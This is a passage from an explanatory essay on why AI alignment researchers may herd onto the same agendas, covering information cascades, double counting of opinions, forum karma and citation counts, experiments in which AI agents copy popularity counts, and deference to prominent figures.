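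Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014), in *Congested Observational Learning*, calculated how much a group can learn this way. With signals of precision 0.6 and no crowding, the public evidence can never justify more than 69% confidence in either option. If avoiding ten extra competitors is enough to make people give up an option they know is better, confidence ends above 93%. If it takes a hundred, confidence ends above 99%. Learning stops for good only when crowding makes people move between the options regardless of their signals, and slight crowding can do this only once the public evidence is nearly conclusive. But with slight crowding, the group also takes much longer to reach that point. A specialty with a few dozen members might never become crowded enough for the correction to start.

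Whether a wrong herd lasts also depends on the form crowding takes. In the example, each new arrival lowers the value of joining, without limit. If people instead care only about an agenda's share of the field, and care mildly, they never have enough reason to leave and a wrong herd can last. An agenda with a fixed stock of good problems would resemble the example, while one that keeps generating new problems might not become crowded at all. Headcounts can mislead when crowding is unlimited, because people end up alternating between the two options, and each has about half of them even though nearly all believe the same option is better.

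Many researchers, however, prefer a popular agenda because it has working code, colleagues who can find a bug, and mentors with places to offer. Reversing the sign in the example means that each person already on a sound agenda adds 0.05 to the value of joining it. Noor now copies Maya even when her own signal favours the other agenda, because the odds are then even and A already has somebody on it. Everyone after her copies as well, so the field relies on Maya's signal alone, which is wrong 40% of the time.

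When researchers value company, cascades also lose the fragility that makes ordinary ones easy to repair. Suppose twelve people are on A, a public finding of precision 0.6 favours B, and the next researcher's own signal favours B too. She now thinks A has only a 40% chance of being sound. But joining A is worth 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 to her, while B, where she would be alone, is worth 0.6, so she joins A even though she thinks it is probably unsound. Eyster and colleagues conclude more generally that a herd is practically certain if people have any taste for conformity and their signals are bounded.

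In alignment, crowding gives researchers a reason to avoid popular agendas, while access to mentors, tools and funding gives them a reason to join. No one has measured which effect is stronger. An established researcher with their own tools and funding can look for neglected problems more easily than a newcomer who needs a mentor, and training programmes bring in newcomers faster than the field has created permanent posts. Crowding probably does least to prevent herding among people choosing an agenda for the first time.

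### Researchers publish their reasons

The strongest objection to applying the model is that alignment researchers argue in public. They explain in papers and long posts why they chose an agenda, so their signals are no longer private. A group that can see all the earlier evidence, and not just the choices, eventually settles on the sound agenda.

How much this helps the field depends on whether people have time to read. In the version without crowding, Omar's signal favours B and both the others are on A. He is right 53% of the time if he follows them, and 60% of the time if he first finds out what Noor's signal was, because in one case out of three he discovers that she had evidence for B and picked A on a coin toss. If the right choice is worth two years of useful work, the improvement is worth almost seven weeks, so Omar should certainly read Noor's post.

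The gain from checking shrinks as evidence accumulates, though, because checking can never help by more than the chance that copying would be wrong. When the popular choice is already 95% likely to be right, a rational newcomer will give up at most 5% of its value to check it, and may have several dozen agendas to check. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that if learning a predecessor's reasons takes any time or effort, people eventually stop asking, and wrong cascades remain possible. Published reasons are also often incomplete, since someone explaining a choice will usually give one or two arguments and leave out what they took from others. If each person in the model sees the evidence of the person just before them, but not of anyone earlier, a wrong cascade can still last forever.

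Forming one's own view takes more work than reading someone else's. In several models that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, a group does not reliably learn the truth if gathering evidence takes even a little effort, including when signals are unbounded or choices are finely graded. People who can easily copy others leave the investigation to them. If they also copy imperfectly, say from a vague impression of what the field is doing, they can end up less accurate than if each had investigated alone. In that situation, the few who depart from the majority are better informed on average than those who follow it, because they have investigated for themselves.

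Some evidence is also hard to put in writing. A researcher may give up on a method after a year in which every experiment needed one more adjustment, yet have no argument that would persuade someone who wasn't there. Researchers who examine an agenda and decide not to join may write nothing, so newcomers see only those who joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted something but not how many have had the chance. In this model, a cascade can only run towards adoption, and in a large population one does, whether or not the thing is any good. People who know roughly how late they have arrived can do better, since a small number of adopters after many years suggests that others considered it and declined.

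The objection therefore holds for agendas supported by an argument or experiment that a reader can check in an afternoon, but it is much weaker for those that rely on experience or on forecasts about systems nobody has built.

### Mistaking followers for independent judges

Publishing beliefs can worsen herding if readers lose track of where those beliefs came from. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studied people who treat every earlier opinion as if its holder had formed it alone. If such a person sees 100 diners enter restaurant A one after another, they count 100 pieces of evidence for it, while a fully rational person would count about two.

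Suppose five researchers in turn state exactly how confident they are in A. Their signals have a precision of 0.6, and they favour A, A, B, B and B. Taken together, the signals put the chance that A is sound at 40%. Now let each researcher multiply together the odds that all the earlier ones announced, and then adjust for their own signal:

| Researcher | Signal | Stated confidence in A | Correct confidence in A |
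|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | A | 60% | 60% |
| Noor | A | 69% | 69% |
| Omar | B | 69% | 60% |
| Priya | B | 84% | 50% |
| A fifth researcher | B | 96% | 40% |

Omar mistakenly counts Maya's signal twice, once from her own statement and once from Noor's, which already included it. Priya counts it four times, and the fifth researcher counts it eight times. Confidence in A therefore rises even though every new piece of evidence is against it.

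Eyster and Rabin simulated a group with every advantage that the earlier results call for, including unbounded signals and the ability to state beliefs to any degree of precision. After ten people, those who reasoned correctly gave the true answer a chance of 5% or less in only 0.2% of runs, compared with 11% of runs for those who mistook followers for independent judges. In that 11%, people went on to become certain of the wrong answer.

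Bohren (2014), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, found that less extreme versions of the mistake are also harmful, because people who greatly overestimate how much new information others' choices carry can become entrenched in a false belief despite contrary public evidence. People probably can't avoid the mistake completely. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2016) argue that correct reasoning calls for only limited imitation, since most of what a crowd does repeats the same information, but that few people could fully discount the repetition.

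Herds formed by rational copying and herds formed by double counting differ in how sure their members are. When two answers start out equally likely, someone who reasons correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming 99% sure of the wrong one. At a precision of 0.6, a rational cascade leaves an onlooker only 63% confident in the popular agenda. If a field has converged on an unsound agenda and most of its members are nearly certain of it, rational copying alone is a poor explanation, and double counting is a better one.

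## Social proof from karma, citations and other popularity counts

People often rely on social proof, taking votes, counts or crowds as evidence of quality. A popularity count gives a researcher nobody to ask for reasons, unlike a colleague's decision to join an agenda.

Bayes' rule gives the right weight for a popularity count. Suppose 30% of a forum's posts about promising agendas score above 100, and 20% of its posts about unpromising agendas do. A score above 100 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 3/2, which makes it as strong as one private signal of precision 0.6, however many people voted.

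Counts can also cause herding even when nobody draws any conclusion from them. If a website puts popular posts at the top, earlier votes affect what later readers see, and someone who never comes across the case for agenda B can't weigh it, however well they reason. The cascade model leaves this effect out, because it assumes that everyone knows about both agendas and copies earlier choices because of what they imply.

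### How karma works

Many alignment researchers post and argue on three connected websites. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning with a lot of material on AI. The Alignment Forum, run by the same team, is for technical alignment research. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. All three score posts, comments and users with points called karma.

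LessWrong asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so an upvote doesn't necessarily mean the reader thinks a post is correct. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Anyone can also cast a strong vote by holding the button down. The table gives some of the weights that jimrandomh lists for LessWrong, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same figures.

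| User's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

On LessWrong, one strong upvote from a user with 10,000 karma counts as much as ordinary upvotes from nine newcomers. The rationale is that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. This keeps a crowd of strangers from taking over the rankings. However, users earn karma through earlier votes, so people whose writing was popular have the most say over what becomes popular next.

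LessWrong's traditional front page ranks posts with a formula from the technology site Hacker News, which moves a post up as it gains karma and down as it ages. The EA Forum's front page works on the same principle. LessWrong's moderators also "curate" about three posts a week. These get a star and go out to a mailing list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, more than half of whom typically open the email. A few moderators can therefore give a post far more readers than most voters could.

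The LessWrong team came to think that its ranking tied discussion too closely to the latest posts. *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* (2024) describes the team's first trials of personal recommendations. The team later made a mixed list the default for logged-in users, with half the posts chosen by karma and age and half by a recommendation engine that used each reader's history. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* reports that people in a randomly chosen test group clicked 20–30% more often than others, but mainly because the engine showed them the most clickbait-like posts. Readers seemed to vote on such posts at least as much as on others, so votes did little to correct the problem. The team ended up requiring half the recommendations to be more than a year old and accepted that this meant fewer clicks.

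Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, where they have a second karma score. A vote from someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both scores. Everyone else takes part through LessWrong, according to the AI Alignment Forum's launch announcement. The second score can reflect the views of a more specialised group, but Alignment Forum members who vote on LessWrong can also see the general score, so the scores are not independent.

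Comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum have a separate vote for agreement. According to the EA Forum's user manual, agreement votes don't affect a comment's karma or position. Readers can therefore upvote a careful objection even if they mark it as wrong, which helps unpopular arguments stay visible. This doesn't protect a post that argues for an agenda if readers use the main vote to express doubts about that agenda.

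### What one early vote can do

A simplified ranking rule shows how much can depend on a single vote. Let each post have

rank score = karma / (age in hours + 2)

Suppose two equally good posts appear at the same moment, and each quickly reaches 3 points. A user with 10,000 karma happens to open the first one and gives it a strong upvote, which takes it to 12. The front page shows only posts with a rank score of at least 1. A post gains half a point an hour while it is on the front page and nothing after it drops off.

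The second post drops off after two hours with 4 points, while the first stays for twenty hours and finishes with 22. The difference between them has doubled from 9 points to 18, although every reader ignored the scores and judged the posts on their merits. Both posts gained points at the same rate while people could see them. A commenter on LessWrong's FAQ page similarly complained that good early comments stay on top while good late ones go unnoticed, and proposed sorting by upvotes per view instead.

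Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to LessWrong, described a case of this in the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, a November 2025 post about relying on other people's conclusions. During an argument over one of Dai's comments, another reader cited its 31 karma from 15 votes as a sign that people found it valuable. Dai replied that an early strong upvote had put the comment in the "Popular Comments" section of the front page, where others might then have upvoted it without seeing the discussion it belonged to. Dai was defending the comment's substance at the time, so this reply went against Dai's own interest, but it doesn't establish how many of the later votes came from the front page. The EA Forum's *Forum update* (2023) describes a trial of a section with the same name, which picks out recent comments with high karma and other signs of quality.

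In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) used a five-month experiment on a social news site to separate the effect of an early vote from the quality of the comment. They randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a fake upvote, gave others a fake downvote and left the rest alone. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no comparable lasting effect, because other readers offset them with upvotes.

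People on that site were more likely to upvote a comment that looked underrated than to downvote one that looked overrated. If alignment researchers behave the same way, an undeserved early upvote will distort the rankings for longer than an undeserved downvote. But people can only correct an undeserved downvote if they still see the comment, which is less likely on a site that sorts by score.

### Topics with a large audience

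Karma also depends on how many people feel able to vote. Suppose 40 readers can follow a technical post about agent foundations and 30 of them upvote it. Another 400 can follow a post about how the community runs its conferences, and 120 of them upvote it. With one point per vote, the conference post gets 120 karma and the technical post gets 30, even though the technical post was upvoted by 75% of the readers who could follow it, compared with 30% for the conference post.

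EA Forum staff have made this argument about their own site. All ten of its highest-scoring posts from 2022 were about the effective altruism community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. The staff worried that the top posts would mislead readers about what the forum covered, and that writers would write more of whatever earned karma. Some users objected that posts of interest to the whole community should score well on a community forum, and that high-scoring posts are reliably interesting and readable. Both sides could be right, since most people may enjoy reading the high-scoring posts even if scores are a poor guide to which work matters most. The forum now ranks community posts lower by default.

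In alignment, the same effect could favour an agenda that newcomers already know from their courses, such as interpretability, over one that requires unfamiliar mathematics. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of karma across agendas that adjusts for audience size. LessWrong's default ranking boosts posts about rationality or understanding the world, a change the team made when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else. The boost affects how AI posts rank against other topics, but not how alignment agendas rank against each other.

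Citation counts have a similar problem. Among the safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences, an interpretability paper could collect up to 656 citations from others on its own agenda, while an agent foundations paper could collect at most 26. A newcomer who compares the most cited paper of each would mainly learn which agenda has more people. Citations also take years to accumulate, and authors cite papers for many reasons other than agreement, such as to criticise them or because reviewers expect it.

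### Songs by unknown bands

Measuring how much an item's popularity depends on its earlier popularity would require running history several times with the same items. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people to a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some visitors saw no information about anyone else. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

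When people could see the counts, the most popular songs pulled further ahead of the rest, and different songs did well in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and fortieth in another. Every world had the same songs, and the researchers assigned visitors at random, so the difference must have come from early choices and luck.

The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts could influence visitors only as information. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, much as a forum sorts posts by karma. Both effects were stronger in the second version, so sorting by popularity seems to add to the herding that the counts alone produce.

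### AI agents choosing papers

In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) adapted the Music Lab to research papers, with AI agents as the readers. Each of the 1,000 agents was a fresh run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, in random order, and listed those it would choose to read in full, with no limit on the number. In five communities of 100 agents, each agent also saw how many earlier agents in its own community had chosen each paper. Agents in the other five communities saw no counts.

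| Outcome | No counts | Visible counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once in any of the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that made up 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Average difference between communities | 0.073 | 0.106 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and would be 0 if agents chose every paper equally often and close to 1 if they all chose the same one. The last row gives the share of one community's choices that would have to move to other papers to match another community's. Part of the gap in that row comes from the shorter lists, since small numbers vary more by chance. When Chupilkin compared equal numbers of choices, the figures were 0.087 and 0.107, and the Gini coefficients hardly changed.

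Visible counts narrowed the agents' choices even though every agent could see every abstract. They also made early luck last longer. If a paper was ten percentage points more popular than expected among a community's first ten agents, it was 3.1 points more popular among the remaining ninety when counts were visible, and 0.2 points when they were hidden.

A second experiment tested the effect of early popularity. Chupilkin took 20 papers, each chosen by between 10% and 70% of the independent agents, and set up ten pairs of new communities with ten agents each. In one community of each pair, ten papers picked at random started with five fictitious selections and the other ten started with none. In the other community, the starting counts were swapped. Agents chose a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and about 14% of the time when it didn't. The gap was slightly larger among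 the last five agents in each community than among the first five.

The 46-point gap is very large, but the cue was also hard to miss. The first agent in each community saw the number 5 beside ten papers and 0 beside the other 104. The result might have been quite different if the agents had been choosing between papers with 40 and 45 selections. Some of the gap may also come from papers without a head start losing attention to those with one. The agents ran at a low reasoning setting and only had to name papers, not read them. They were also copies of one model with the same instructions, while human researchers have their own interests and knowledge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

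### Whether the popular items were also the better ones

Following the crowd would do little harm if the most popular items were usually the best, and the Music Lab found that this was partly true. Its researchers measured a song's quality by how often people downloaded it when they could not see any counts. The best songs rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well. Most songs were in between and could end up almost anywhere. "Lockdown", which ranked 26th among the visitors who chose independently, was one of these.

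Shared taste mattered even more to Chupilkin's agents. Across all 114 papers, the popularity rankings with and without counts had a correlation of 0.953, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All 1,000 agents chose one particular paper. The counts mostly made common favourites more dominant. Only papers of middling appeal got head starts.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let real download counts build up, then showed some of their 12,207 participants the counts in reverse, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. People downloaded fewer songs overall, but the very best songs gradually recovered. A good enough item can therefore overcome a bad start if people keep trying it.

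For alignment, these results suggest that karma can help a reader skip weak posts but is little help in judging the many competent posts in between. All of these experiments also defined quality as what people or agents choose when they can't see each other's choices. That is close to what most people mean by quality in songs, but it fits research agendas poorly because an unsound agenda could appeal to every researcher independently. The various counts also differ from one another. The choices of Chupilkin's independent agents had a correlation of 0.29 with the papers' citations and 0.04 with their downloads, and letting agents see other agents' choices improved neither correlation.

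No known experiment has tested whether karma affects which agenda a researcher works on. Choosing a song is free and takes minutes, while a researcher may spend months choosing an agenda, taking advice from mentors and considering a particular job. A vote count's influence could easily fade over that time, but it could also persist, because people seldom apply to work on something they have never read about. LessWrong has shown randomly chosen users a different front page, so researchers could run a similar trial with newcomers and record which mentors they later apply to.

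### Narrower topics in AI-assisted research

Researchers who use AI tools to find a topic may choose similar ones even without popularity counts. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five AI research systems, each paired with five language models, to generate 219,655 research ideas across 12 scientific fields. Each idea started from five existing papers and a request for something novel. Tang and Yang measured variety by converting each idea into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then averaging the distance between pairs of ideas from the same research area.

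The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%. The AI ideas were less varied in 11 of the 12 fields, including computer science but not mathematics. They were also closer to the five starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited any of the five. Using several models instead of one would help only a little, since ideas from different models were just 0.570 apart. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the study, produced the least varied ideas, although newer models may do better.

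The narrowing in Tang and Yang's systems came from what the models have in common. It was not herding, because the systems did not see one another's ideas, but it could still mislead people looking for independent agreement. If ten newcomers each ask a language model what to work on and get similar answers, they may seem to have reached the same conclusion separately, but their evidence is closer to one signal than to ten. The AI ideas also anticipated popular topics less well than the human follow-up papers did, covering 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords in their fields compared with 36.5%. They tended mainly to elaborate on existing work.

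*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a narrowing in published research, based on 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6% with the adoption of AI. Most of this work used older kinds of machine learning, such as models that analyse large datasets, and scientists who took up AI early may have been more productive to begin with. If the tools do cause these changes, each scientist has a good reason to adopt them even though the field explores less.

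## Deference to prominent researchers

Deference means adopting a conclusion because of who holds it. Everyone does this on most questions, usually with good results, but it can lead to herding when hundreds of people hold a view that only a handful of them have examined. Newcomers who all ask one prominent researcher what to work on are no more independent of one another than newcomers who all ask the same language model.

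### What counts as deference

An engineer who checks a prominent researcher's case for an agenda and finds it sound has learned by argument, even though the idea came from someone else. If the researcher later changed sides without giving a reason, the engineer would still have grounds for the belief, but someone who had deferred would not. It can be hard to tell whether one has been convinced by an argument or has deferred. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022) warns that people often think they are weighing a speaker's technical reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also give one-sided reasons by leaving out the counterarguments.

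A researcher can also obey an employer without deferring about what is true. If her manager assigns her to evaluations, she can do the work well and still believe that interpretability is more promising. Large projects need people to accept decisions in this way. Her obedience becomes deference only if she comes to believe the project's working assumptions because her manager holds them, which can easily happen, since managers often do know more.

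Deference also differs from social proof, because a person who defers has somebody particular in mind, whose record others can check.

### Independent impressions

Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, uses two terms to help people track what they have taken from others. An independent impression is what a person would believe without giving any weight to what others believe, though it can draw on their reasons. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account what others believe and how trustworthy they seem. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea behind these terms probably goes back to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted name for people's opinions before they factored in each other's.

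Readers can go badly wrong if they mistake one kind of belief for the other. Suppose a prominent researcher starts from even odds that agenda A is promising and finds evidence that raises them to 3 to 1. Five colleagues each have a private signal of precision 0.6 against A, which multiplies the odds by 2/3. They know the prominent researcher's opinion but not one another's signals, so each correctly concludes that the odds are 3 × 2/3, or 2 to 1, and says that A is probably promising.

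A newcomer now hears six people in favour of A. If she treats all six opinions as independent impressions, she multiplies 3 by 2 five times and gets odds of 96 to 1, a probability of 99%. But the six people's combined evidence gives odds of 3 × (2/3)^5 = 96/243, a probability of 28%. She has counted the prominent researcher's evidence six times, so it outweighs the five signals against A. If the five colleagues had reported their independent impressions, which were 40% each, she could have calculated the correct 28%.

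Aird advises people to keep the two kinds of belief separate, to be willing to report an independent impression even when experts disagree with it, and to say which kind they are reporting. A commenter on Aird's post doubts that anyone can keep the two separate for long, because each influences the other.

### What twenty opinions are worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of a large group. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of years an agenda needs to produce a usable method. Their estimates are equally accurate, with an error variance of σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of all n estimates then has an error variance of

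σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m people made estimates whose errors were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty opinions with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent opinions. If the correlation is r, a group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent opinions, which is 2 in this example.

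| Correlation r | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Moderate deference is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5 between researchers' estimates. Suppose 20 researchers and a well-known colleague form independent, equally accurate estimates, and each of the 20 then reports the midpoint between their own estimate and the colleague's. Any two midpoints have this correlation. Each midpoint is more accurate than a single estimate, with half the error variance. But the average of all 20 is only about as accurate as the average of four original estimates, because the colleague's estimate makes up half of it. If the 20 had reported their original estimates, a reader could have averaged 21 independent ones.

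No one seems to have measured how correlated alignment researchers' errors are. Some correlation would exist even without deference, because people who took the same courses and read the same papers will share some errors.

### Reasons to defer

A newcomer would need nearly three years to spend two weeks on each of the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's review. Somebody who has worked on an agenda for a decade knows things that a two-week reader would miss, such as which promising experiments failed. Philosophers who defend intellectual authority often ask whether a person would be right more often by following an expert than by judging alone. By that test, a researcher who is right 60% of the time should follow one who is right 75% of the time.

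Deferring to an expert may make the group less accurate even when it makes each researcher more accurate. In the cascade example, 101 independent researchers were each right 60% of the time, and their majority verdict was right about 98% of the time. If they had all followed the expert, each researcher would have been right 75% of the time, but so would the majority.

Some defenders of deference go further and argue for epistemic modesty, the view that people should give their own opinion no special weight. The usual argument is that if two people are equally able and well informed, an outsider would have no reason to prefer either opinion, so neither person should prefer their own just because it is theirs. According to the EA Forum, Gregory Lewis's post on modesty distinguishes "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", which is much the same distinction as Aird's.

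To defer well, people need to know where a colleague's opinion came from as well as how good the colleague's judgement is. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident in an agenda and an equally able colleague is 80% confident. If both started from even odds and their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 19 × 4 = 76 to 1, so the engineer should become almost 99% confident. If the colleague has instead seen all the engineer's evidence and more, the engineer should adopt the 80%. Averaging the two opinions would give about 88%, which is wrong in both cases.

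People who accept all this can still disagree about which belief should guide their choice of agenda. Aird acts on all-things-considered beliefs. A commenter replied that if everyone did so, they might all work on the scenario that the community considers most likely, whereas people who followed their independent impressions would spread across scenarios roughly in proportion to the evidence for each. The commenter added that these people would also understand their own plans better and find the work more motivating.

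Aird accepted the points about understanding and motivation but not the one about spreading out. People have different skills, so it can be best for Alice and Bob each to work on what the other thinks important. A community can also deliberately divide its effort among several possibilities. The commenter pointed out that this requires people to know how much effort is already going into each one.

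Suppose 60 of 100 researchers initially favour research direction A and 40 favour B. The field splits 60 to 40 if they follow their own impressions, but nobody works on B if they all defer to the majority. Deferring would be reasonable if each impression were independent and had a 60% chance of being right, because the odds in favour of A would be more than 3,000 to 1. But if most of the 60 got their impression from the same course, the majority is weak evidence, and the field has good reason to keep some people on B.

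### What followers miss

Copying a conclusion is easier than copying the reasoning behind it. Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Dangers of deference*, points out that people who hold an opinion only because someone else does can't update it properly when new evidence arrives. Suppose a mentor favours an agenda because she expects AI capabilities to grow smoothly, but then capabilities jump. The mentor knows she has to reconsider, but a student who copied her conclusion may not know that it depended on smooth growth.

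Followers also have less reason to look for evidence, since they expect to defer regardless of what they find. Some adopt beliefs the leader doesn't hold, because they guess the leader's beliefs from his or her behaviour. For example, if a prominent researcher publicly praises an agenda to stay on good terms with a funder, followers may take the praise as sincere and plan their work around it. Benson-Tilsen adds that when people allocate money based on opinions they took from others, they create opportunities for hype and fraud.

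Deference can also build on itself if people choose whom to follow by looking at whom others follow, so a researcher can gain a large following mostly through early luck. Suppose two equally good researchers start with one follower each, and each newcomer picks one of them with a probability equal to that researcher's current share of followers. By the time they have 100 followers in total, there is a 20% chance that one of them has at least 90. If newcomers tossed a coin instead, a split this uneven would almost never happen.

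Benson-Tilsen recommends that people give substantial weight to what they can see for themselves, without asking them to give up deference. One reply to the post suggests a compromise in which researchers who hope to discover something new can defer to others about what is worth investigating, and treat a trusted colleague's surprising opinion as a reason to examine the evidence before adopting that opinion.

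### Whom people in the field follow

An October 2022 survey about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach or exceed human ability across most tasks, provides the most direct evidence on whom people defer to. Its organisers suspected that many of the forecasts in circulation came from the same few people, perhaps ten, and that everyone was treating them as independent. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* described a case from around 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. They had all heard it from smart people they trusted, and when the commenter asked a couple of those, the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, but the others' agreement had added no evidence for his forecast.

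*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports a survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each was given at least twice as often as any of the rest. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and developed many of the early arguments about AI risk. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who consulted all three might therefore have heard something closer to one opinion than to three.

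The survey was open to anyone who saw the announcement, so its respondents may not be typical even of forum users. The organisers also did not clearly distinguish deferring from having one's own view. People may like to think of themselves as independent, and one commenter suggested that the real question was "Who do people claim to defer to?" The true amount of deference was probably higher than reported, especially as some of the people named less often may have deferred to those named most. The answers are also four years old and concern forecasts, not research agendas.

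*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, deals more directly with the choice of agendas. It reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was what mistakes the field had made. Four of the experts said that people did not think enough for themselves, and some named Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as people whose views others adopted. Alex Turner worried about hero worship. Ole Jorgensen thought there were probably "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

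Four out of 17 is a minimum, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available. The experts disagreed with one another more than the interviewer had expected, and nine of them criticised the field's reliance on theoretical arguments, mainly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. By then, many senior people were willing to contradict the field's founders, though newcomers may have been less willing.

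Later surveys have mostly asked people what they believe, not whom they defer to. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) found that alignment researchers could predict quite accurately how promising their colleagues considered various research directions. Researchers who want to defer to the field's opinion therefore know roughly what it is, but the finding doesn't show how many of them do so. *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* (2026) put a series of polls to 14 researchers, who could explain their answers, and then to the wider community. Asking for explanations helps, but only a direct question about sources would show how many separate judgements a result reflects.

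### When a star scientist dies

The early deaths of leading scientists provide something close to an experiment on how such figures affect their fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared the subfields where these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

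After a star died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published almost 9% more. Within five years, these extra papers made up for the missing ones. The increase was largest for the most influential work. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, while their output of weakly cited papers did not increase.

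Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas and outside literature. They did not generally overturn the stars' findings, so the results don't show that the stars had been wrong.

The stars do not seem to have kept these people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the main government funding panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. This fits their finding that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a more highly cited star, but by only about 4% after that of a less cited one. Comparisons like this are less secure than the main result, because the two groups of subfields may have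 differed in other ways.

The outsiders may have stayed away because they deferred to the star's judgement about where the subfield should go, or because they expected a hostile reception. Either way, a prominent researcher can apparently narrow a field without trying to. How far this applies to alignment is uncertain, and Azoulay and colleagues advise against extending their results to fields with a different social structure. They found hints that fewer outsiders arrived where a subfield's members often worked together or where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels. If that pattern is real, a small, closely connected field could stay narrow even after its leading figure has gone.

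### The exchange about decision theory

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen gives an example from personal experience. In 2016, Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which was then a major part of the agent foundations agenda. When people asked why, Benson-Tilsen explained that a better theory might reveal what kinds of agents are possible and how to set an AI's values. This was true, but it hid how the choice had come about. Looking back, Benson-Tilsen would rather have first said, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and then given the longer explanation.

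Benson-Tilsen thinks that many people in the community followed Yudkowsky into technical research at the same time, and that the community put too little effort into persuading the world not to build human-level AI. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "distributed correlated failure" and attributes it to deference, but still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject.

Benson-Tilsen proposes that people say openly when they are deferring. Listeners would then hear that Yudkowsky believes something, not that everyone does, and they could check whether he really believes it and direct their objections to him. Benson-Tilsen also wants people to stay open to approaches they cannot evaluate or would not want to pursue themselves.

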